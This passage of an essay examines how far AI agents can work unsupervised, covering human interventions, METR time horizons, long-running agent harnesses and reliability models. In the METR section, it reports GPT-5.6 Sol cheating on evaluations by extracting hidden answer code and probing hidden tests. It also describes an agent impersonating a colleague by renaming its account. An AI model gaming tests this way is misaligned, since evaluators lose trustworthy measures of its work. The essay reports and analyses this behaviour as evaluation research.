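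Another Anthropic study gives some idea of what people gain by steering. In January 2026, Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, compared Claude's success rates with the time each task would take a person. The data came from a million conversations on the Claude.ai website and a million transcripts from the API, through which other companies' software uses the model, all from November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half after analyzing Claude's real-world failure*. Claude's success rate was 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours on the API and about 19 hours on the website, as summarised in *Economic index primitives*.

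On the website, people can break a job into steps and correct each one before going on, which may explain why Claude succeeds at tasks more than five times as long. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of steering, because website users and software developers give the model different work. Skill in using the model also matters. Anthropic found in its next report that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newcomers, even after accounting for the type of task and the model, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. If a company's staff steer the model less than before, it could therefore be because they have learned to write better briefings.

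### What an intervention shows

Suppose the employee stops her agent three times during the supplier comparison. First she corrects a price it copied wrongly. Then she tells it that her company rejects suppliers who take more than a month to deliver. Finally her manager asks for a fourth supplier, so she changes the task.

All three count as interventions, but a more capable agent would not have prevented them all. It would have copied the price correctly, and it might have found the delivery rule if the company had written it down where the agent could look. No improvement in the agent would have stopped the manager from changing his mind.

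Anthropic had Claude identify the apparent reasons for 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 turns that Claude Code ended itself. The table lists only the common reasons, so the shares don't add up to 100%. The last column is an interpretation and does not come from Anthropic.

| Why the work stopped | Share | Could a better agent avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| **User interrupted** | | |
| To give technical context or corrections | 32% | Often |
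| Agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Often |
| User had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No |
| User wanted to do the next step | 7% | Perhaps, if trusted |
| User changed the requirements | 5% | No |
| **Agent stopped** | | |
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | Sometimes |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Often, with access |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Sometimes |
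| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | No |
| To get approval | 11% | Perhaps, if trusted |

A better agent might therefore prevent about half of the interruptions. The first row combines interruptions caused by the agent's errors with those caused by information it never had. More skill would reduce the errors, while access to the company's files, or a memory of earlier jobs, might do more about the missing information.

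When the agent stops on its own, the reason depends less on its skill. Almost a quarter of these stops concern access or approval, which the user or her employer must grant. Most often, the agent stops to offer a choice between approaches, and these stops are harder to interpret. The question wastes the user's time if she would be happy with any of the layouts the agent proposes, but she would want to be asked if one proposal includes delivery costs and another leaves them out.

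A lower number of interventions is not always better, because a company could reduce it quickly by training its agent to guess when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic trains Claude to ask instead, and Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Some interventions may also have been unnecessary, as when people in the robot experiments redirected a machine that was not yet stuck.

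OpenAI reported in September that over half of successful long tasks involved an intervention, but it did not define the term or give the reasons for the interventions. Most may have been responses to errors, or most may have come from researchers who saw an early result and had a better idea. People probably change their minds more often when doing research than when preparing an expense report, since they often start an experiment without knowing what they will want to do next.

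### Evidence from outside and a better measurement

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, describes how an outside team based mainly at Princeton tested agents with no steering. The team gave the agents the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed what the agents had written and rejected both attempts.

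The agents' own automatic reviews had caught many of the faults that the experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. A supervisor might well have redirected them at that point, but the experiment had no steered agents for comparison, so it can't show how much one intervention would have helped. Two papers are also a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

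Other inquiries have looked at how much AI speeds up research rather than how often people intervene. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR recently investigated this inside Anthropic and estimated that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown where people are still needed. Google was more cautious about its own position. In *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), it found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, with some parts "getting automated" while people remained involved.

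Researchers could settle whether newer models need less steering by counting the interventions per task on a fixed set of tasks and repeating the count with each new model. The briefing and the harness would have to stay the same, and the people helping the agent should not know which model they were working with. They would record how long each intervention took and whether it corrected an error, supplied missing information or changed the task. Experts would then judge the finished work, so that an agent could not score well by guessing instead of asking.

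If interventions occur independently, about 40 tasks per model would usually be enough for such a study to distinguish an average of three interventions per task from an average of two. It would need more if the tasks were uneven. The tasks would also have to stay private, or later models might learn the answers in training.

A company with its own records could run a cheaper version by assigning a random share of its researchers' new tasks to an older model. Random assignment would keep changes in what people delegate from being mistaken for improvements in the agent. In October, OpenAI could have done this with the model it was using in March and compared how often researchers had to step in with each model.

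## Are longer tasks the next threshold?

A person who hands over one day's work at a time has to write a briefing and review a result for each day. Suppose the supplier comparison grows into a project to replace half the company's suppliers, which would take the employee 160 hours, or about a month. With an agent that can manage eight hours of work at a time, she has to hand over twenty pieces. At fifteen minutes for each briefing and an hour for each review, she spends 25 hours. With an agent that could manage forty hours at a time, she would hand over four pieces and spend five hours, if each review still took an hour.

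But checking a week's work probably takes longer than checking a day's. If it takes five times as long, she spends 21 hours, not much less than before. As with the chains of steps, the time she saves depends on how quickly she can check the larger result.

### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizon is the best-known evidence that agents can take on longer work. It is the length of task, measured by the time skilled humans need, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times most tasks by paying skilled professionals to finish them as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates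 or times from quality checks.

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the examples of training a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories), which takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model, which takes about four hours.

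METR then connects a model to a harness, makes adjustments on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that predicts the chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. With the steepness of the curve fixed at a convenient value, the calculation is:

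chance of success = time horizon ÷ (time horizon + task length)

On this simplified curve, an agent with a 16-hour horizon completes 67% of eight-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 33% of 32-hour tasks. METR estimates the curve's steepness separately for each model, so the real percentages differ from these.

When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. Their success is also less random than the curve may suggest, since a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every 16-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it had put at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

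METR corrected a statistical mistake in its calculations in March 2026. The values below for models up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Lee read them off METR's chart after the correction. The value for GPT-5.2 is half the value for Opus 4.6, based on Lee's description.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
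| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | added to the chart in May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then appeared to speed up. In January 2026, before the correction, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR's older, smaller set of tasks gave 109 days for the same period, so the choice of tasks alone changed the estimate noticeably.

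The uncertainty about individual models is even larger. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon in the table doubled every 3.4 months. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time would be 4.8 months at the lower end and 2.1 months at the upper end.

### Where the measure runs out

To find the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

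A second problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to identify the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
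|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, as METR normally does | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

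METR has since changed what it tests. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with an emphasis on long, difficult work. On 20 November it published a larger update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

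The new tasks should let METR track progress past 16 hours again. But METR has only estimated how long the added tasks would take people, and timing skilled professionals on month-long jobs would be slow and expensive. As tasks get longer, the horizon will depend more on such estimates.

### How an agent outlasts its context window

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent that works for days produces far more than that. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, warns that researchers often confuse window size with the length of task an agent can do. An agent that keeps good notes can finish a long task with a small window, and even a model with a huge window may retain nothing the next day. The survey also finds that the harness often limits task length more than the model does.

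A common method is compaction, in which the harness replaces older text with a summary when the context window fills up. A summary can leave out something important without anyone noticing. If the employee says at the start that no supplier may take more than a month to deliver, and the summary omits this rule, the agent will go on as if she had never said it. Developers therefore keep instructions and plans in files, divide the work among subagents, and use a timer to restart the agent at intervals.

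In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues combined these methods in a ten-day research project at Salesforce. They asked an agent to reproduce a published result about reinforcement learning, which says that a model breaks down if it trains on attempts by a version of itself that is too far out of date, and that a mathematical correction prevents this. A person checked on the agent once a day.

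The harness woke the lead agent 211 times. Each time, the agent read short files containing the current state, the plan and the person's earlier decisions, and the harness kept it from stopping until it had acted and updated the files. The agent read at most forty lines of any log, while subagents read the rest and sent back summaries. Nijkamp and colleagues report that the agent kept track of the work through all 47 resets of its context.

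Subagents did most of the work, using routine models in 403 sessions and stronger ones in 35. If work failed review, the subagent tried again with the reviewer's comments. If it failed again, the work went to a stronger model and, if necessary, to the person. A separate reviewer, which had seen none of the earlier conversation, examined plans and evidence before expensive steps. It made seven critical findings in 30 reviews. In one review, it found that a model could pass the automatic check on a set of problems without solving them, so the lead agent had the set rebuilt.

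The agents also took over some supervision from people. Three subagents working without guidance had failed to explain why each training step took 958 seconds. The lead agent then wrote down six possible explanations, each with a prediction, and sent a subagent new directions every thirty minutes. Within one session, the time per step fell to 180 seconds.

The person still set the goal, capped the computing budget and answered the agent's questions. The agent escalated 25 matters over the ten days, and nine decisions were reserved for the person. At fifteen minutes each, the escalations would have taken about six hours. More usefully, the agent could continue with other work until the next daily visit, so nobody had to be on call.

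This was a single project run by the system's designers, who present it as proof that such a harness is possible and make no claim about how often it would succeed. The task also suited the agent unusually well, because other researchers had already chosen the question and published the answer, so the agent could work toward a known result.

### What breaks as tasks lengthen

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks to find out where agents fail. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of actions that could complete it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website takes at least eight. They made tasks longer by inserting steps that the agent couldn't skip or by joining several tasks. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and they collected more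 than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

Performance fell sharply as tasks grew longer. A robot that could reliably move one coloured cube might fail completely when it had to do three steps in a row. Some decline is inevitable, because small error rates compound over many steps, as they did over the ten fields of the expense form.

On longer tasks, bad planning and forgetting also became the main causes of failure. One agent that was moving a database did easy steps in a disastrous order, deleting the backup before it had finished transferring the data. The files in the Salesforce project address these weaknesses by keeping the plan and the person's decisions outside the model's context.

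A language model sorted the failures into types, and it agreed well with human experts on a sample of 40 runs. A larger limitation is that the study used older models, GPT-5 and Claude 4, which date from 2025. The study also counts tasks joined together as one longer task, whereas METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone won't be enough and that agents need better methods for planning and memory. The types of failure alone don't establish this, because a better model might also plan better and forget less.

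### Could an agent that lasts a month continue indefinitely?

Perhaps task length will stop limiting agents once their horizons are long enough. To finish a month-long task, an agent has to make a plan, keep usable notes, recognise when an approach has failed, and resume after its context has filled up many times. A year-long task seems to need the same skills, used more often. An agent that can work for a month may therefore already have every skill it needs to work indefinitely. If so, horizons would at some point start to rise much faster than they have so far, and usefulness might jump with them.

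Whether this happens depends on how an agent's risk of failure changes as it works. Suppose an agent with a 16-hour horizon is equally likely to go irrecoverably wrong in every hour. It would complete 71% of eight-hour tasks, close to the 67% on the simplified curve above. But it would complete the 160-hour supplier project only about once in a thousand attempts, compared with about once in eleven on the curve. METR's tasks up to 16 hours can barely distinguish these possibilities. To continue indefinitely, an agent would have to do better than in either case, by catching its own mistakes before they ruined the work.

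A sceptic can reply that staying on track through a long chain of reasoning is a different skill from doing each step well. Later conclusions in a project depend on earlier ones. An agent's notes often record what it concluded but not why, so after a reset it can't tell a wrong conclusion from a right one. If it misreads a delivery record in the first week and concludes that a supplier is unreliable, it may spend the next three weeks planning around that mistake. Most month-long projects also involve other people, who have their own plans and change their minds.

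Long tasks are also harder to learn from. Chen and colleagues find that a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, because it doesn't show which of thousands of steps was at fault. Developers respond by rewarding good intermediate steps. The survey warns that if researchers use the same assumptions about progress to train agents and to evaluate them, the evaluation may miss the faults that training introduced.

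The Salesforce project supports the optimists in one respect, because the agent continued despite 47 context resets. It also suggests that a separate reviewer might catch errors of direction, since one that took no part in the earlier reasoning found seven serious problems. But it is unknown how many problems the reviewer missed, and the agent was working toward a known answer, which most month-long projects don't have.

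The sceptics have better evidence from more open-ended work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tried to find the budget at which a person becomes better value than an agent. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours, worth about $2,500, for each 1% improvement. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run. Agents were better value than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model.

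At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 would pay a person for 22 hours, so the most successful agents were competitive for a few days' worth of human work. They then fell behind, though they could have kept spending. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. The contest had also been running since 2024, so the easy improvements were gone. Newer models might do better. Still, the result is consistent with the test led by researchers at Princeton, in which agents with six days to answer open research questions kept pursuing directions that their own reviews had criticised. Both sets of agents had time left to change course, so more time alone would probably not have helped much.

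### From test tasks to real projects

Even an accurate horizon of a month would not mean that agents could do a month of an employee's work. The people METR times are new to the task, and someone who knows the project could often finish much sooner. Agents in METR's studies also did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

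In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that these weaknesses make the measure almost meaningless. The tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few penalize mistakes, and few require careful use of a limited resource. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. If the human times were all wrong by the same factor, the length of the horizon would change but the doubling time would not. The difficulties missing from the tasks are a stronger objection because they may matter more in longer projects. For example, our employee can't ask a supplier for a quotation twenty times to see which wording works best.

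The exponential trend seems to extend beyond programming, but its speed varies by domain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) found that horizons for operating software through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at similar rates. If horizons double every four months, that gap is a delay of roughly two years. Self-driving was improving more slowly, at 0.6 doublings a year.

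The most direct comparison is with real work inside AI companies. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those that agents can handle at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Part of the gap comes from how METR counts time. Naam notes that an expert in the field might work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If that explains a full factor of ten, a three- or fourfold gap remains.

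If the gap stayed that size, about two more doublings would close it. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's agents improved much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, so the gap was widening. The success rates behind this finding have the problems described earlier, including that researchers chose which tasks to delegate, but they are still a reason to doubt that each doubling on the chart doubles the length of the real tasks people can delegate.

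Where a longer horizon does carry over, it should help most when it lets a person leave the agent alone overnight. If an employee goes home at five and returns at nine, an agent that works four times as fast as she does could do 64 hours' worth of her work overnight. Getting from 16 hours to 64 takes two doublings, or about eight months at the recent pace. People who can queue up several shorter jobs needn't wait that long, and OpenAI's researchers already seem to do this. For a single connected project, though, an agent that is still making progress in the morning could be much more useful than one that stops in the evening.

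An agent that could run for a month instead of a night would save her less time than one might expect from the difference in length. She is at her desk every morning anyway, and spending ten minutes reading the agent's notes could prevent weeks of work based on a misread delivery record. However long the agent could run, she would skip that check only if she already trusted it not to make such mistakes.

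## Is reliability the barrier?

An agent with a 12-hour time horizon fails half the tasks that take a person 12 hours, so an employee can't forward its supplier comparison to her manager without reading it first. Unreliability and the checking it makes necessary were the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

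### From a 50% chance to 99%

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from a 50% horizon to higher success rates. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. A 24-hour task is then like two 12-hour tasks in a row, and an agent that completes half of the 12-hour tasks will complete a quarter of the 24-hour ones. In general:

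chance of success = 2^(−task length ÷ T50)

T50 is the 50% time horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, so Ord calls T50 the agent's half-life. Solving for the task length gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = T50 × log₂(1 ÷ p)

The longest task an agent can do is its half-life multiplied by 0.32 for an 80% success rate, or by 0.0145 for 99%. An agent with a 12-hour half-life can therefore do tasks of up to 3.9 hours with 80% reliability, but only about 10 minutes with 99% and one minute with 99.9%.

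We would expect a constant risk if a task had many steps, any of which could ruin it, and agents seldom recovered from mistakes. A constant risk also means that reliability improves as horizons lengthen, but with a delay. For the 99% horizon to reach 12 hours, the 50% horizon has to grow 69-fold, or about six doublings. Ord put the delay at about four years when horizons were doubling every seven months. If they double every four months, the delay is about two years.

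The half-life curve fits METR's results for six agents roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, but it doesn't fit the results for the people METR timed. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant risk of failure would put their success rate below 1% at 12 hours, but it was above 20%. People may recover from mistakes better than agents do, or the figures may combine strong and weak performers, which would produce the same pattern.

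### Does the risk fall as a run goes on?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use when a risk changes over time:

chance of success = 2^(−(task length ÷ T50)^κ)

When κ (kappa) is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. When κ is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on, as with a machine that is most likely to break in its first weeks. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Larger models failed less often overall, but their κ was no lower. This would mean that scale makes errors rarer but doesn't make agents recover from them more like people do. Hamilton warns against drawing strong conclusions from this because the data are limited.

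In a reply, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that the risk probably falls. The table shows how that would affect an agent with a 12-hour horizon. The last column uses the simplified version of METR's curve from the discussion of longer tasks.

| | Constant risk | Falling risk (κ = 0.7) | METR's curve, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 16% | 20% |
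| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 2.4 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 7 minutes |

If the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, the agent looks better on long tasks but worse on work that must be very reliable. All three curves have to pass through 50% success at 12 hours, so an agent that does better on tasks longer than that must do worse on shorter ones.

The data can't show which curve is right. Hamilton's curve fitted METR's results better for seven models, and METR's curve fitted better for seven others. Ord notes that the fitted Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's, a wider gap than in the simplified table. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 such tasks, and METR has 228. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long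 Software Tasks* treats even 95% as too high a success rate to measure with confidence. A correction that METR (2026) made in March lowered even the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The 80% horizon is easier to test. In METR's original study, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A constant risk of failure would make it about three times shorter, and κ = 0.7 would make it five times shorter, so the result favours Hamilton, although the ratio varies more across individual models.

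| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 59 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% horizon if the risk is constant | 19 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 80% horizon if κ = 0.7 | 12 minutes | 57 minutes |
| METR's 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 27 minutes |

Sonnet falls between the two predictions. Opus 4.5 falls far below both, and a κ of about 0.48 would be needed to match its result. Ord had therefore expected the model's κ to be closer to the human value, but the fitted value was similar to those of other models. He is puzzled by this and suspects noise.

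Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, points out that "80% success" also has two meanings. It can mean an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, or on a task picked at random from all tasks of that length. The second is a stricter standard, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it. Moss's estimates of the 80% horizon differ by about a factor of ten between the two. Someone delegating familiar work may care about the first, while a company that lets agents take on whatever tasks come in should plan with the second.

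A horizon curve cannot show that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with the agent having a half-life of 32 hours on them, and half are hard, with a half-life of two hours. The agent will complete 45% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of 32-hour tasks. If it had a single half-life, a 45% success rate at eight hours would mean only 4% at 32 hours. The risk therefore seems to fall during a task, even though it is constant within each one.

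Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this and proposes a test that uses repeated runs. If the risk is constant during a task, the chance that two runs both succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If the risk falls, two runs should both succeed less often than that. Zhao found no model for which METR's data clearly showed a falling risk. In the older of METR's two data releases, the results for the five strongest models suggested a rising risk. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

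The test depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that difficulty is distributed the same way across short and long tasks. A rising risk might also just mean that the time a task takes a human is a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. But Hamilton's curve no longer supports the hopeful interpretation that agents become more reliable as they work.

For the employee, the mix of tasks may matter more than the shape of the curve. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If an agent fails mostly on particular tasks, a company can find the jobs it always gets right and give it only those. It could be 99% reliable on those jobs even if they take far longer than ten minutes.

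### Measuring reliability separately from success

Whether a company can sort jobs like this depends on how agents fail, and a single success rate doesn't show that. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve metrics. The final version of their paper covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, one more than the preprint. They tested the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant that can browse the web and open files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only the 26 airline tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors.

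| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five identical runs of each task | Agents often fail tasks they can do; they choose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | Failing tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Most cope well with failing tools, but rewording still trips many |
| Predictability | Agents rate their own confidence after each task | Average confidence is more accurate, but often doesn't separate good results from bad |
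| Safety | A language model looks for broken rules and grades the harm | Newer models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs on every task scores 0.36. One that always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest has the same overall success rate but scores 1. The employee would much prefer the second agent, because she could learn which jobs to keep for herself.

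Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose much more than reliability over 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has since added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four are noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. The team also stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers, which had been available in an input file and on public websites. The tracker doesn't yet cover newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

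The gap between accuracy and reliability is less clear than these results suggest, because the two scores have different scales. In the tracker, the least reliable agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability score of 0.69, while the most reliable has 74.6% and 0.87. Accuracy rises far more in points, but the two gains are closer when each is measured as a share of the distance to a perfect score. The most reliable agent has 70% fewer failures than the least reliable one, and its reliability score is 58% closer to perfect.

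An agent that repeatedly fails the same task also counts as consistent. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, almost as high as the best agents, while one with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest score, 0.55. Models may therefore become less consistent as they improve from failing nearly everything to succeeding half the time. This could account for some of the slow progress in reliability.

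The results on predictability are harder to dismiss. If an agent is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help anyone decide what to check. The employee needs the agent to be more confident in its good comparisons than in its bad ones. The tracker measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agents score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate one, which is right 80.0% of the time, scores 0.54. If it wrote a hundred supplier comparisons and got twenty wrong, a perfect score would let her use the ratings to find those twenty, but at 0.54 she would have to read nearly all hundred.

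Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan used only two benchmarks, which is a narrow sample, and tried only one harness on each. In *New Paper*, a summary of the preprint, they list ways they could be wrong, including their choice of metrics, though they fixed those before running the experiments. They don't expect reliability to become perfect in three years, as a straight line through their results would suggest, because they think getting from 90% to 99% is about as hard as getting from 99% to 99.9%.

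### Where errors enter a long run

An agent that can't predict when it will fail might still notice an error along the way. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. For each run, they looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure and for anything in the record that could have exposed that fault.

They give one example from outside the sample. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

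In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through. Most faults were bad decisions despite adequate information, or facts the agent invented. If the risk were constant throughout a task and agents completed half their tasks, the fault would typically enter about 42% of the way through. Faults this early would fit the falling risk Hamilton describes. But a failed run often continues well past the fault, as the wait for Alex Turner did, which makes the fault look earlier as a share of the run.

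In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained information that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on that information. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the problem. Usually the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so the problem returned.

Wang and colleagues then judged which controls could have caught each fault.

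| Control | Share of failed runs where it could have helped |
|---|---|
| An independent reviewer that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files or websites | 43% |
| A rule for stopping when progress stalls | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |

Returning to an earlier saved state would have been enough to fix only 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have made the same mistake again.

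These shares are upper limits, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. An AI model, Claude, did all the annotation, and the study didn't measure how well human experts would agree with it. The sample also contains only failures. It can't show how often agents noticed an error and recovered, because most of those runs succeeded. The Salesforce project's experience with a separate reviewer suggests that the most promising control in the table can work in practice.

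### Retries, checks and better models

The strongest reason to doubt that reliability is a separate barrier is that companies can often improve it by running an agent again when it fails, adding a reviewer to the harness, or waiting for a better model.

Retrying helps less than it appears to, because an agent tends to fail on the same tasks each time. GPT-5, for example, was inconsistent on only about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon. If it succeeds half the time on those, five attempts raise its overall chance of at least one success from 50% to 66%. If the attempts were independent, that chance would be 97%.

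A retry also requires that somebody can detect the failure and undo it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability as a dimension of reliability for agents that act on outside systems, and notes that most of these agents' failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. An average failure rate doesn't show how many are catastrophic. Wang and colleagues cite work on agents that resumed from a saved state and could repeat payments they had already made.

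Automatic review can make an agent's work more reliable. Suppose an agent gets one comparison in five wrong, and a reviewer rejects 74% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. About one in sixteen of the comparisons that pass will then be wrong. The reviewer would have to catch 96% of the wrong ones to reduce that to one in a hundred. It is unlikely to catch that many if it relies on the same summary as the agent and never checks the original quotations.

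The case for waiting is that 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at almost the same pace, doubling every 207 and 204 days in METR's original study. On the half-life model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours completes 63% of eight-hour supplier comparisons. It would complete 99% once its horizon reached about 550 hours, which would take 22 months if the horizon doubled every four months. With κ = 0.7, reaching 99% would take 33 months.

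Rabanser and colleagues doubt that agents based on language models are on course to become so accurate that measuring reliability separately would no longer matter. But they think each further "nine" is equally hard to gain, which agrees with the half-life model, where each one takes the same number of doublings. They disagree with optimists mainly about whether the doublings will continue. On this evidence, failures probably do become rare as capability grows, after a delay of years. Greater capability may not make agents better at recognizing when they have failed, since the most accurate agent in the tracker is among the worst at this.

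### Which uses need 99%?

The delay matters only for work that nobody checks. If a check catches every mistake, the point at which the employee can skip it is:

success rate needed without a check = 1 − cost of the check ÷ cost of a missed mistake

Some invented costs show how widely the answer varies.

| Job | Cost of the check | Cost of a missed mistake | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
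| Expense form | $5 | $50 | 90% |
| Supplier comparison | $50 | $5,000 | 99% |
| Payment to a supplier | $5 | $50,000 | 99.99% |

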